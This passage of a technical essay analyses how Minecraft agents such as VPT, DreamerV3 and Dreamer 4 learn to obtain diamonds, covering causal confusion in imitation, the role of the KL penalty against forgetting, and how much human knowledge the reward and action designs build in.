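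An agent can make mistakes like this without reward training. When Jucys and colleagues told STEVE-1, an instruction-following agent built on the imitation-only version of VPT, to chop trees, it ran to a village house and spent several minutes destroying it. Village houses are partly wooden, so the agent may have got some of the wood it would have got from trees.

### Causal confusion

The villager case resembles causal confusion, a wider problem in imitation learning where a policy predicts the demonstrator's action from something that accompanies the action but does not cause it. In the standard example, a policy learns to brake when it sees the car's own brake light.

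Suppose an obstacle blocks the road for 10 frames in every 100, and the human driver brakes in exactly those frames. A light shows whether the driver braked in the previous frame. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on predicts the driver correctly in 98 of the 100 frames, and is wrong only in the first frame with the obstacle and the first frame after it clears. When this policy drives the car, it never brakes, because the light never comes on. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that a policy with low imitation error can still fail, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the policy gets into.

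An early version of VPT may have had a similar problem. Players do nothing in 35% of frames, but the cloned policy often did nothing in more than 95%. Baker and colleagues reduced the problem by deleting idle frames from the training data. They also found that policies that chose each key independently were idle more often. Another possible cause is that a player who has been still for a second usually stays still for a little longer, so a policy that copies this pattern has trouble moving again once it stops.

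There is some evidence that larger models and more data reduce causal confusion. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, built a small version of the braking problem, in which a network receives an obstacle signal, a brake-light signal and three signals of pure noise. They scored each network by

c = log p(brake | obstacle, no light) − log p(brake | light, no obstacle).

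The score is high if the network responds to the obstacle and negative if it responds more to the light. Deeper networks learned to respond to the obstacle faster.

Yue and colleagues trained policies with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on up to about 7,000 hours of human play across many games. These policies receive their own previous actions as well as the screen, so they can repeat what they just did without using the screen. To test for this, the team swapped about half the frames for frames from other scenes in the same game, kept the actions the same, and measured how much the policies' predictions changed. Except with the smallest dataset, larger policies and those trained on more data generally relied more on the screen.

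This is encouraging, but the measure shows only that a policy uses the picture, not that it uses the right part. A policy that attacks villagers under leaves could still score very well. The same policies also struggled in a maze in the shooting game Quake, where the player has to press three red buttons to unlock a door. Without a written instruction to press the buttons, the policies often failed to press all three. Yue and colleagues found this unsurprising, because a missed button is only a small departure from the recorded behaviour. But the human players went that way in order to press the buttons, so the policies had learned the route better than the reason for taking it.

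*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a robotics paper, gives less reason to expect scale to help. It describes causal confusion as a persistent hazard for which each known fix either works on one version of the problem or requires an expert to keep correcting the policy. It also analyses a case in which copying an input is the exact solution to the imitation problem, so no amount of data would remove the shortcut. The two findings are compatible, because a large network with plenty of data can learn from the 2 frames in 100 where the brake light is wrong, but more recordings of the same kind won't help if the shortcut is never wrong in them.

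Different kinds of data might help imitation pass on human goals. Yue and colleagues had people watch a trained policy play, take over when it got stuck, and guide it back, then added these corrections to the training data. *GABRIL* (2025) uses eye-tracking to record where a human player looks on the screen, and trains the policy to attend to the same places. VPT used neither kind of data. Its videos showed people recovering from their own mistakes, which are probably not the mistakes a cloned policy makes, so its poor progress may partly reflect a lack of examples of recovery from the policy's mistakes.

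### Better tests for inherited goals

Cloned policies can fail to learn rare actions, even when those actions are essential to the task. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) found that clones of people playing a cooperative card game kept the players' most common convention but lost some of the rarer ones. VPT's results show a similar pattern. Chopping trees fills many frames of video, while making and placing a crafting table takes only a few, and the policy got past the table only after training on recordings with more toolmaking. Its earlier failure to advance may therefore reflect the lack of a goal, or just too few examples of the next step.

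Changing the available tools tests more directly whether a model has learned goals. In *The Imitator Game* (2026), a robot watches a person do a task and then has to achieve the same result with whatever objects are available. Nine models performed steadily through the easier levels, but their performance collapsed when they had to use a different kind of object for the same purpose. They had learned to reproduce movements much better than intentions. In Minecraft, *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that leading agents were weak at recognising their own errors and did worse on harder versions of the same task. An agent would need to do both well to recover from setbacks and change its methods, though the result doesn't isolate the effect of imitation.

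Cloned policies can be good at inferring goals when researchers supply the list of possible goals. *GRAIL* (Elhadad and Meneguzzi, 2026) trains a separate policy for each candidate goal, then checks which policy best predicts an agent's actions. Because this method doesn't assume that agents act optimally, it is better at recognising the goals of agents with consistent biases, for which it raised the F₁ score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) by more than 0.5. The result shows that behaviour can contain enough information to identify a goal. VPT had only one policy and no list of goals, so it would have had to learn both the possible goals and the signs of each from unlabelled video.

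Researchers could also look for goals inside the network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes on reward-trained agents and found evidence that they represent their future moves in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and less clearly in a small version of Pac-Man. A similar probe could be trained on the imitation-only VPT's activations to predict which item the agent will make a minute later. The baseline would be a simple predictor given only the agent's inventory and current view, since the usual order of items already makes the next one easy to guess. If the probe did better than this baseline, and altering the activations it reads changed what the agent went on to make, that would be good evidence that imitation had passed on something like a goal.

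## VPT after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning turned a policy that rarely got further than making a crafting table into an agent that made an iron pickaxe in most ten-minute games and occasionally a diamond pickaxe. Its progress depended on which recordings it had imitated first, and on a KL penalty that kept it from moving too quickly away from the behaviour it learned from them.

### The task and the reward

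Baker and colleagues gave the agent ten minutes, or 12,000 actions, to make a diamond pickaxe in a new world. To save computing power, they used a version of VPT with 248 million parameters, about half the size of the largest. Each run of about 1.3 million games took six days on 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs, most of which ran Minecraft. The learning algorithm, phasic policy gradient, is a variant of PPO that makes extra passes over the same games to improve its estimates of future reward.

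The team wrote the reward by working backwards from the diamond pickaxe, listing what each item requires and roughly how many of each item a player would gather.

| Item | Reward for each | Number rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1/8 | 8 |
| Plank | 1/20 | 20 |
| Stick | 1/16 | 16 |
| Cobblestone | 1/11 | 11 |
| Crafting table, wooden pickaxe, stone pickaxe, furnace | 1 | 1 of each |
| Coal | 2/5 | 5 |
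| Torch | 1/8 | 16 |
| Iron ore, iron ingot | 4/3 | 3 of each |
| Iron pickaxe | 4 | 1 |
| Diamond | 8/3 | No limit |
| Diamond pickaxe | 8 | No limit |

Items that players gather in bulk earn little each, because otherwise the agent might collect planks and neglect the crafting table. Everything before the diamond adds up to 24 points, and three diamonds and a diamond pickaxe add another 16. The agent also earns points for some items that the recipes don't require. The team included torches, for instance, because they expected them to help by lighting the mine and keeping enemies away, but the agent rarely placed any.

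The discount factor was 0.999, so a reward 970 actions away, the number a human takes to get a crafting table, kept about 38% of its value. A reward 10,000 actions away kept only about 0.005%, and finding a diamond often takes more actions than that.

### Where each starting point led

The main experiment compared four runs with the same rewards.

| Starting policy | KL penalty | What the agent learned to get |
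|---|---|---|
| Random network | No | Occasional sticks |
| General imitator (all web video) | Yes | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces, but no iron ingots |
| Early-game imitator | Yes | Everything, including a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |
| Early-game imitator | No | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The general imitator reached an average reward of about 13, roughly the total for every item on the list up to the furnace (8 points) plus three pieces of iron ore (4 points). It never learned to smelt the ore. The early-game imitator, which had trained further on videos of the first few minutes in a new world, reached about 25.

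This extra imitation alone had not taught the policy to make any new items. Its benefit appeared only after reinforcement learning, so how well a policy trained by imitation plays beforehand is a poor guide to how much it can learn from reward.

A preliminary experiment supports the same conclusion. The team compared two models as starting points for reinforcement learning: the early-game imitator and a model that had copied contractors building houses and could already make stone tools. The house-builder improved faster at first, but after 800,000 games the early-game imitator was ahead and showed signs of smelting iron. A plausible reason is that the contractors had been told to use only wooden or stone tools, so their recordings gave little practice with iron. Web players in a new world have no such restriction. If so, having recordings that covered the later steps, even thinly, mattered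 more than starting with a policy that was already good at the early ones.

Baker and colleagues ran each version only once because of the cost. The gaps between the four main runs are probably too large to be due to chance, but the preliminary comparison ended with only a slight difference in reward, so it deserves less weight.

### The comparison with human players

The best agent did better than the paid players on two of the three hardest items.

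| Item | Agent | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

Both columns cover ten minutes of play, but the human players were in the first half of a 20-minute game. Training on ten-minute games rewards speed, whereas a player with 20 minutes has time to prepare more carefully, so the comparison probably favours the agent slightly. In its announcement of the project, OpenAI said the agent had a human-level success rate on the items leading up to the diamond pickaxe, which is a fair summary if "human-level" refers to the first ten minutes of play.

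The agent fell well short of players at the last step, making a diamond pickaxe. About 80% of the players who got a diamond within ten minutes also made the pickaxe in that time, but the agent made one in only roughly one in eight of the games where it got a diamond. The pickaxe takes three diamonds, so the agent may often have run out of time before finding enough. It also had little practice at this step. Making one pickaxe earned 8 points, and the agent did so in 2.5% of games, so this added only about 0.2 points to its average reward of 25.

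### Forgetting a skill before it pays

In catastrophic forgetting, a network loses an old skill while it trains on something else, because the same weights serve many skills. An update that makes the policy more likely to chop a tree also changes what it would do in front of a furnace. If the agent never reaches a furnace, no reward corrects the change, and thousands of such updates can destroy its ability to use one.

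Forgetting is especially damaging when the agent must obtain a long chain of items. The general imitator was trained on videos of players smelting iron, so it may have had some latent ability to smelt it. This ability could earn no reward until the agent had learned to get wood, tools, ore and a furnace. By then, the updates that taught those earlier steps might have erased it.

In the run without a KL penalty, progress stopped after about 100,000 games, and the agent obtained only the four items that the early-game imitator could already make. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agent lost the ability to make a wooden pickaxe while it was getting better at chopping logs and crafting planks.

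### What the KL penalty does

The penalty is an extra term in the training loss:

L = ρ KL(π_pt, π_θ) = ρ Σₐ π_pt(a | h) log [π_pt(a | h) / π_θ(a | h)].

Here π_θ is the policy in training, π_pt is a frozen copy of the imitator, h is what the agent has seen so far, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The second expression follows the usual convention of weighting the average by the first policy. The penalty is therefore largest when the new policy almost stops doing something the imitator would have done.

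The opposite direction, KL(π_θ, π_pt), averages over the new policy's actions and would protect rare skills much less. Suppose the imitator opens a furnace with probability 1% in some situation, and training cuts this to one in a million. The penalty VPT used, before multiplying by ρ, is about 0.082, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. In the opposite direction, the penalty is about 0.010 and would hardly rise even if the probability fell to zero.

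The two directions also penalise new behaviour differently. If training raises an action's probability from one in a million to 50%, VPT's penalty is about 0.69, while the reverse penalty is about 6.2. VPT's version therefore penalises the agent relatively lightly for adopting a new action and heavily for abandoning an old one. This suits a task where the agent must improve on the imitator without losing skills it will need later.

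The team found that a high ρ prevented the agent from pursuing reward properly, while a low ρ failed to protect its skills. They started ρ at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each of about 4,000 rounds of training, so the penalty was much weaker by the end, with ρ at about 0.027.

The penalty also changed how the agent explored. Many reinforcement learning algorithms include an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for acting more randomly. With N possible actions, the entropy of a policy equals log N − KL(π_θ, uniform), so an entropy bonus amounts to a KL penalty whose reference policy chooses uniformly at random. VPT's penalty replaced this random reference with a human-like one, so when the agent has not learned which action is best, it defaults to what players tend to do.

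The run without the penalty is harder to interpret because removing the penalty also removed the protection against forgetting, the pull towards human-like exploration, and the restraint on large updates. At the usual learning rate, the agent without the penalty didn't even learn to collect logs, so the team tried five rates and reported the best, which was about a seventh of the usual one. This was fair to the method, but it meant that the runs differed in learning rate as well as in the penalty. The result is strong evidence that the penalty helped, but weaker evidence that it helped by preventing forgetting. A more direct test of forgetting would have been to give the partly trained agent some planks and a crafting table and see whether it could still make a wooden pickaxe.

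### Why small prior probabilities matter

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only after the agent has produced it. Suppose a policy would smelt iron in one game out of every 10 million. Over 1.3 million games, the probability of seeing this at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,300,000 ≈ 12%.

The policy would most likely never smelt iron during training, so the reward for an iron ingot would have no effect. A policy that smelted iron once in 100,000 games would do so about 13 times, which gives the algorithm something to reinforce. A researcher who watched either policy for 1,000 games would almost certainly see no smelting, so two imitators can look equally incapable but differ greatly in what they can learn.

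The probability also changes during training. Suppose a policy reaches a furnace with iron ore in one game out of 1,000, and smelts the ore in one out of 10,000 of those games. It then smelts ore in one game out of 10 million. If the agent learns from milestone rewards to reach that point in half its games, smelting should occur once in 20,000 games, or 65 times in the whole run. The milestones and the human prior can work together in this way because each learned step gives the agent more opportunities to find the next one by chance.

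Forgetting can cancel the benefit. If the chance of smelting once everything is ready falls from one in 10,000 to one in 10 million while the agent learns the earlier steps, there is only about a 6% chance that it will smelt at all during the run. The agent would be very good at reaching a furnace but would almost never smelt anything there, which is roughly what happened with the general imitator.

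These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody measured how often the imitators would have smelted iron. Baker and colleagues say the general imitator failed because its starting probability was too low, but the example shows that forgetting would produce the same result. VPT's KL penalty doesn't rule out forgetting, because it applied only to situations in the agent's own games, and early in training those didn't include a furnace with iron ore.

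### What reward added

The agent trained to imitate early-game play could do some of the steps needed to get a diamond, but it almost never put them together. After reinforcement learning, it carried out the steps quickly and in order, and it obtained an iron pickaxe in four out of five games.

The team also saw the agent dig in efficient patterns, explore caves, and burn its old wooden pickaxes as fuel once it was ready to make iron tools. The agent returned to crafting tables it had placed earlier, even though the reward for cobblestone encouraged it to leave them behind.

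Human players do many of these things too, so the agent may have learned the habits from video and used them more often once they were rewarded. Baker and colleagues don't trace the origin of each habit. Returning to a crafting table looks like pursuit of a goal, but reinforcement learning could also have made it part of a routine over a million games.

Reward could not produce behaviour that the starting policy almost never tried. A randomly initialised network learned almost nothing from the same rewards, and the general imitator did not learn to make iron ingots even when rewarded for them. In this experiment, pretraining on human video made the important actions likely enough to occur, and reinforcement learning then made the agent perform them reliably in sequence.

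### Later evidence on forgetting

Experiments in other games have tested the forgetting explanation more directly. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) divide a task into situations close to the start, which the agent visits constantly, and far ones, which it reaches only after mastering the close ones. They measure how the agent's skill in the far ones changes.

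In Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player crosses a series of dangerous rooms, researchers trained an agent from Room 7 onwards and then made it start from the first room. Its success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably while it was learning the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching Room 7 again, but never returned to its original level. In a four-stage robot task, an agent that could already do the last two stages learned no faster than one trained from scratch. When it also rehearsed situations from its earlier training, it completed all four stages 80% of the time.

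VPT's situation is closer to the team's experiment in NetHack, a game about exploring randomly generated dungeons. The starting policy had learned to imitate AutoAscend, a rule-based program, but rarely got beyond the first level. Further training with reward alone made it worse. With a KL penalty like VPT's, the policy's score rose from about 5,000 to over 10,000. Wołczyk and colleagues also started the agents at level 4 and found that the penalty preserved and improved their play there. VPT did not include this kind of test, and the result makes forgetting a more convincing explanation for the run that stalled.

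The NetHack results also show that a KL penalty like VPT's can fail to preserve skills the agent doesn't use early in training. One part of the dungeon is a box-pushing puzzle that gives no immediate reward but unlocks equipment the player needs later. Agents with the KL penalty had trouble keeping this skill because at first they never got far enough to reach the puzzle. Agents that rehearsed the expert's own games kept practising it and did better. Minecraft agents also reach iron smelting late, so rehearsing clips of players using furnaces might have helped the general imitator more than a stronger KL penalty would.

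Preserving old behaviour does not always help. In Montezuma's Revenge and the robot task, the KL penalty failed completely because it made the agent copy its old policy in early situations where that policy had not learned what to do. VPT avoided this problem because its imitation model was trained on many hours of video of people starting new worlds.

A robotics experiment suggests that the same penalty can also speed up learning when there is no collapse to prevent. In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) trained a large model that controls a robot arm from images and written instructions. They applied the KL penalty in the same direction as VPT, but reduced it to zero after 300,000 steps. The reference policy had imitated 2,000 expert demonstrations.

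| Training method | Steps | Success on familiar tasks | Success on altered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 82% | 62% |
| PPO | 1 million | 75% | 64% |
| PPO, starting from the imitator | 1 million | 87% | 69% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 1 million | 93% | 77% |
| PPO | 2 million | 92% | 77% |

With the penalty, PPO reached the same performance in half as many steps. This agent didn't start from the imitator's weights, so it learned the demonstrated skills through the penalty, which also helped it retain them. Starting from the imitator's weights without a penalty helped less, particularly on tasks that needed different movements.

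Poyarkov and colleagues found that weaker penalties gave worse results, and that keeping the penalty at full strength throughout gave 86% and 75%. VPT's strong penalty that fades therefore seems sensible, though the details are uncertain because each result comes from only one or two training runs. The weakest penalty also did worse than no penalty at all (68% against 75% on familiar tasks), which is hard to explain except as noise or a quirk of the set-up.

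Other recent work finds that reinforcement learning causes relatively little forgetting. In tests on language models and a robot model, *RL's Razor* (2025) found that reinforcement learning erased fewer old abilities than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. The further a model's outputs moved from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence, the more it forgot. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that, in a language model with 3 billion parameters, reinforcement learning left more of the original circuits intact but learned the new task more slowly. It adds that KL divergence doesn't fully predict what a model forgets.

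These findings are consistent with VPT's. Reinforcement learning can cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning and still cause too much. Most of these tests also measure whether a model keeps abilities that its new task doesn't need, whereas VPT had to keep skills that were essential to its task but that it could not yet use.

Network size and training method may also affect forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when large robot models learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning through a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights that trains while the original weights stay fixed. Forgetting returned when the researchers removed the adapter, switched to supervised training, or substituted a network with 12 million parameters. VPT was much smaller than today's robot models and had no adapter, so it may have needed its KL penalty more than they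 would. But adapters don't always prevent forgetting. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites evidence that language models trained with them still lose earlier abilities, sometimes about as much as models trained by updating all their weights.

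## DreamerV3: diamonds from scratch with a learned world model

DreamerV3 learned to get diamonds in Minecraft starting from randomly initialised networks, without recordings of human players. It built a world model from its own play and trained its policy on sequences that the model generated. All ten agents in the main experiment found at least one diamond during training, but by the end they were finding one in only 0.4% of games. The team's choice of actions and rewards also made the task easier to learn.

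Hafner and colleagues released the first version of the DreamerV3 paper in January 2023, and a much revised one appeared in Nature in April 2025 (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*). The algorithm learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, from playing Atari games to controlling simulated robots. Hafner told Scientific American that the team built it without the diamond task in mind, so it contains little knowledge of Minecraft.

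### The world model

DreamerV3 consists of three neural networks. The world model predicts what will follow each action, the critic estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, and the actor, or policy, chooses actions. All three train at the same time on stored experience from the last 5 million steps while the agent keeps playing.

At step t the agent receives an observation xₜ, which includes a 64 × 64 pixel image, its inventory and its health. The world model keeps a running summary hₜ of the game so far, and updates it from the previous summary, code and action:

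hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).

An encoder combines the summary with the new observation to produce a compact code, zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ), where ~ means the model draws the code at random from a distribution. A separate predictor estimates the code from the summary alone, ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ). Because the predictor doesn't need the observation, the model can run without the game. It uses the predicted code and an action to update the summary, then repeats.

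The model also uses the summary and the code to predict the reward, whether the game continues, and the observation. If the agent has been hitting a tree trunk, for example, a good model should predict that the block will vanish and a log will appear in the inventory, with a reward of 1 if it is the first log of the game.

The model trains to minimise

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep.

L_pred is the negative log probability that the model assigned to the actual observation, reward and continuation. The other two terms have the same value, max(1, KL(q, p)), which grows as the predictor's distribution moves away from the encoder's. L_dyn adjusts the predictor to match the encoder, while L_rep adjusts the encoder so that its codes are easier to predict. The encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every situation the same code. To prevent this, DreamerV3 gives L_rep a low weight, and both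 terms stop affecting training once the KL divergence falls below 1.

### Training on generated sequences

The actor trains entirely on sequences from the world model, and the critic mostly does. Each sequence starts from a stored situation and runs for 16 steps, or 0.8 seconds of game time. Few rewards are that close, so the critic has to estimate what lies beyond the end of the sequence. The estimated return at each step is

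Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁],

and at the last step it is simply the critic's estimate v. Here cₜ is 0 if the game has ended and 1 otherwise, γ is the discount factor of 0.997, and λ = 0.95 controls how much the estimate relies on the generated rewards rather than on the critic.

If the nearest reward is a log 40 steps away, no 16-step sequence from there will reach it. But a sequence that heads towards the tree can end 24 steps away, where an accurate critic would give a value of 0.997²⁴ ≈ 0.93, so the actor can learn to approach the tree. The critic learns such values by working backwards from situations where the agent collected a log.

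The actor adjusts its policy π to increase

[(Rₜ − vₜ) / max(1, S)] ln π(aₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + ηH(π).

The first term makes an action more likely if it led to a higher return than the critic predicted. The second is an entropy bonus, which keeps the policy exploring. S is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, and η is 0.0003.

Dividing by S keeps the two terms in balance across different tasks. In a game where returns range over 500 points, it reduces that range to about 1, so the same η still works. The minimum of 1 in the denominator helps when rewards are rare. With 25 actions, the entropy can't exceed ln 25 ≈ 3.2, so the bonus is at most about 0.001. An agent that has found no reward may still have returns that vary by about 0.001 because of errors in the critic. Dividing by that spread would make the errors a thousand times larger than the bonus, and the policy would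 settle on whichever actions the errors made look best. DreamerV3 leaves small returns as they are, so the agent keeps exploring.

The critic also assigns probabilities to a range of possible returns instead of predicting a single number. In the first version, Hafner and colleagues found that this sped up learning, especially when rewards were rare. They suggest this is because returns in such tasks tend to fall into two groups, depending on whether the agent gets the reward.

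DreamerV3 relies on several adjustments of this kind. Hafner and colleagues removed them one at a time and found that each mattered on some tasks but might make no difference on others. heise online's *Study*, a German news report, quotes two outside researchers who disagree about how much this reliance matters. Jan Peters of TU Darmstadt finds the rules of thumb "intellectually unsatisfactory" and probably of little use outside simulations. Georg Martius of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems is more impressed that the same settings work on so many problems.

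As it plays, DreamerV3 uses its world model to keep track of the game and picks each action by sampling from the actor. It doesn't look ahead, though news reports can give the impression that it does. Any foresight it has comes from training. When something goes wrong, a trained agent can adapt only if its policy responds well to the new situation, because it doesn't search for another route to the diamond.

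### One diamond in 250 games

Each agent trained for 100 million steps, which is 58 days of play at 20 actions a second. Training took about nine days on one graphics processor, with 64 copies of the game running in parallel. Each game ended when the agent died or after 30 minutes. In each game, the agent earned 1 point the first time it obtained each of the 12 items. It also gained 0.01 points for each heart of health it regained and lost 0.01 for each heart it lost.

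| Algorithm | Average score after 100 million steps | Agents that ever found a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 9.1 | 100% |
| IMPALA | 7.1 | 0% |
| Rainbow | 6.3 | 0% |
| PPO | 5.1 | 0% |

The maximum score is about 12. PPO, IMPALA and Rainbow are established reinforcement learning algorithms that don't learn a world model. Some agents trained with them got as far as the iron pickaxe.

Hafner and colleagues report in a supplement to the preprint that, at the end of training, DreamerV3's agents obtained a diamond in 0.4% of games, or one in 250. This rate is compatible with every agent finding a diamond eventually, because 100 million steps are enough for about 2,800 full-length games. An agent that averaged one diamond in 500 games would have a 99.6% chance of finding at least one in that many games.

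The first version did worse. Only 24 of its 40 agents found a diamond, in 50 games altogether. The earliest diamond came after 29.3 million steps, or 17 days of play. The revised version had a different network architecture and trained on each step of experience twice as often.

VPT obtained a diamond in almost 20% of its ten-minute games, about 50 times DreamerV3's rate, even though it used the harder native interface. However, it had the advantage of human video and far more computing power. The first DreamerV3 preprint gives VPT's success rate for diamonds as 2.5%, but that is its rate for the diamond pickaxe.

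DreamerV3 may find diamonds so rarely for several reasons. The agent earns no reward during the long search that follows the iron pickaxe. It also got very little practice at the last step. Even if it had found diamonds at its final rate throughout training, it would have found only about 11 in 2,800 games. According to Hafner, the agent becomes fairly good at surviving, but lava and monsters still kill it now and then, which ends some games early.

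In *TransDreamerV3*, Dongare, Kharel and colleagues (2025) suggest that poor long-term memory may explain why DreamerV3 rarely finds diamonds. They write that it "only occasionally solves" the task, but they are describing earlier work, because technical problems kept them from comparing the agents in Minecraft. They replaced part of DreamerV3's memory with a transformer, the kind of network that language models use, and scored higher on Crafter, a simpler survival game. However, their transformer used only the most recent state and action, so longer memory can't explain the improvement. The 0.4% reported in the DreamerV3 paper remains the best estimate of the agent's reliability.

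Newer agents with world models have outperformed DreamerV3 on other tests. In *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, Dedieu et al. report a score of 69.66% on one such test after a million steps, compared with 53.2% for DreamerV3 and 65.0% for people. DreamerV3's diamond rate therefore shouldn't be taken as the limit of what world models can achieve.

### Was the comparison with other algorithms fair?

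All four algorithms used the same actions and rewards, so a simplified game alone can't explain why only DreamerV3 found diamonds. Hafner and colleagues also tuned IMPALA and Rainbow for Minecraft, while DreamerV3 kept its default settings.

The comparison gave DreamerV3 and PPO the same amount of play, but DreamerV3 did much more computation per step. It trained on each stored step 32 times on average, while PPO made three passes over its experience. The team says PPO ran about ten times as fast. With the same computing budget, PPO could therefore have played far more games, which might have changed the result. WinOrGoHome's PPO agent found diamonds in 21 of 100 games after 25 times as much practice as DreamerV3, although its actions and rewards also differed.

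The result is good evidence that DreamerV3 learns more from a given amount of play, but weaker evidence that finding diamonds requires a world model.

### Knowledge gained without reward

Hafner and colleagues tested which training signals DreamerV3 learns from by blocking different ones on 14 tasks. In one version, they stopped errors in predicting reward and value from changing how the world model represented the game. The reward predictor and critic still trained, but they had to use representations learned from other signals. In another version, they blocked errors in reconstructing the observation instead.

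Performance depended mainly on reconstruction. Reward and value signals brought further improvement on only some of the tasks.

This makes sense because the images contain far more information than the rewards. Each image contains 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, so a full-length game gives the model about 440 million numbers to reconstruct. The same game has at most 12 item rewards, and an agent early in training may earn none. Many of the pixels are redundant, but predicting them still requires the model to learn how the view shifts when the agent turns and what happens when it hits a block.

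The agent can therefore gain general knowledge of the game before it has earned enough reward to direct its behaviour. When a reward arrives, the model may already represent trees and tools and only have to learn which situations lead to it. Pretraining on human video gives an agent a similar advantage, but DreamerV3 gets its knowledge from its own play.

DreamerV3's policy and world model learn together, so the world model gets no data on furnaces until the policy has built one. VPT's imitation-trained models had learned from videos of people smelting iron before they could reach that stage themselves. DreamerV3 needs the milestone rewards partly to reach new situations that the world model can then learn from. Human recordings could supply the missing data, and Hafner and colleagues later used them to train Dreamer 4, a successor that learned without playing the game.

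The importance of reconstruction in Minecraft specifically is less certain, because the team's conclusion is about the 14 tasks as a group. Reconstructing images may also not be essential, since *MuDreamer* (2024) modifies DreamerV3 to learn a world model without it. The more general conclusion, that the agent learns a lot from predicting its experience, doesn't depend on image reconstruction.

### How much did people build in?

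According to the Nature paper, DreamerV3 found diamonds "without human data or curricula", but some readers thought this claim was misleading. In an April 2025 discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, *DeepMind program finds diamonds in Minecraft without being taught*, one participant argued that rewarding each step on the way to a diamond amounts to teaching the agent how to get one.

Hafner replied in suddenlybananas's thread that the agent earned a point only for the first of each milestone item in each world. It had no access to videos or text about the game, so there was "a lot it needs to discover by itself". He was surprised that it worked with so little reward, and partly credited the imagined sequences.

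I think the critics are right that the rewards contain a lot of human knowledge. They are sparse, with at most 12 in 36,000 steps, but they mark every stage of the route. They don't specify the recipes or quantities, though. An iron pickaxe takes three ingots, and DreamerV3 earned a reward only for the first, whereas VPT's agent earned one for each. DreamerV3's agents learned to collect several of an item when they needed to, and later in training they made fewer unnecessary ones.

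The available actions also reveal much of the route to the diamond. PyPI's *Minecraft Diamond Env* page, which documents the team's version of the game, lists all 25 actions. Minecraft has more than 350 recipes, but the agent has only seven crafting actions and one smelting action, each for an item on the way to the diamond. It can make any of these eight items in one step once it has the materials and, where necessary, is near a table or furnace. An agent that chooses at random picks each action about once every 25 steps, so it will soon turn its first log into planks by accident. The agent has to find and mine the other four items: logs, cobblestone, iron ore and the diamond.

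Hafner and colleagues adopted single-step crafting from the MineRL competitions. They acknowledge that VPT's interface is harder, but point out that Baker and colleagues also used considerable knowledge of the game to design its action set of 121 mouse movements and 4,230 meaningful key combinations.

Faster block breaking probably helped even more. Hafner and colleagues calculate that if breaking a block of wood takes 400 steps, a random policy with 25 actions would succeed with probability (1/25)⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰. Their step count seems too high for a log, which takes about 60, but even (1/25)⁶⁰ is only about 10⁻⁸⁴. In their version, blocks break within a few steps. If a log took three steps, a random policy would attack three times in a row about twice in a full-length game, though it would also have to be facing a tree.

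The team sped up block breaking, as Kanitscheider and colleagues had, and argued that holding a button for hundreds of steps is not what makes Minecraft an interesting problem. One critic in the thread replied that this is "literally the most basic interaction of the game". Others remembered clicking instead of holding the button as beginners, and one had given up after ten minutes. I think the team's choice is reasonable for studying long sequences of subgoals. But it removes the obstacle that stopped VPT's random agent, so DreamerV3's success doesn't show that a world model would have overcome it.

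### What "from scratch" means here

DreamerV3 learned from scratch in the usual technical sense, since its networks started with random weights and all its training data came from its own play. It also learned "without curricula" if a curriculum means a changing series of practice tasks, like the one Kanitscheider and colleagues used. Every game started with an empty inventory, and the rewards stayed the same throughout training.

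DreamerV3's claim to be the first is more debatable, because WinOrGoHome's agent found diamonds in 2021, apparently without human demonstrations, and succeeded far more often. DreamerV3's clearer achievement is that a general algorithm, with no tuning for Minecraft, found diamonds after much less practice.

It would be useful to train DreamerV3 with a reward for the diamond alone, though it would probably never find a first diamond to learn from, however good its world model became. Even with rewards for 12 milestones, it found a diamond in only 0.4% of games.

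## Dreamer 4: human recordings, a world model and no play in the real game

Dreamer 4, released in September 2025, learned to get diamonds without playing the real game during training. Hafner and colleagues trained a world model on recordings of human players, cloned the players' behaviour, and then improved the cloned policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model. The agent found a diamond in only 0.7% of its test games. The team also trained simpler agents on the same recordings, and these are more informative than that figure because they help to show what each part of the method contributed.

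The team ruled out practice in the game because it wanted a method that could also be used for robots. A half-trained robot can do damage while it practises, and practising in the real world is slow.

### Three phases of training

The recordings are 2,541 hours of play by contractors whom Baker and colleagues paid for the VPT project. According to *Contractor Demonstrations*, a guide to the recordings, they include ordinary play, tree chopping, house building, and games in which people had 20 minutes to craft a diamond pickaxe. Dreamer 4 therefore learned partly from people who were trying to get diamonds.

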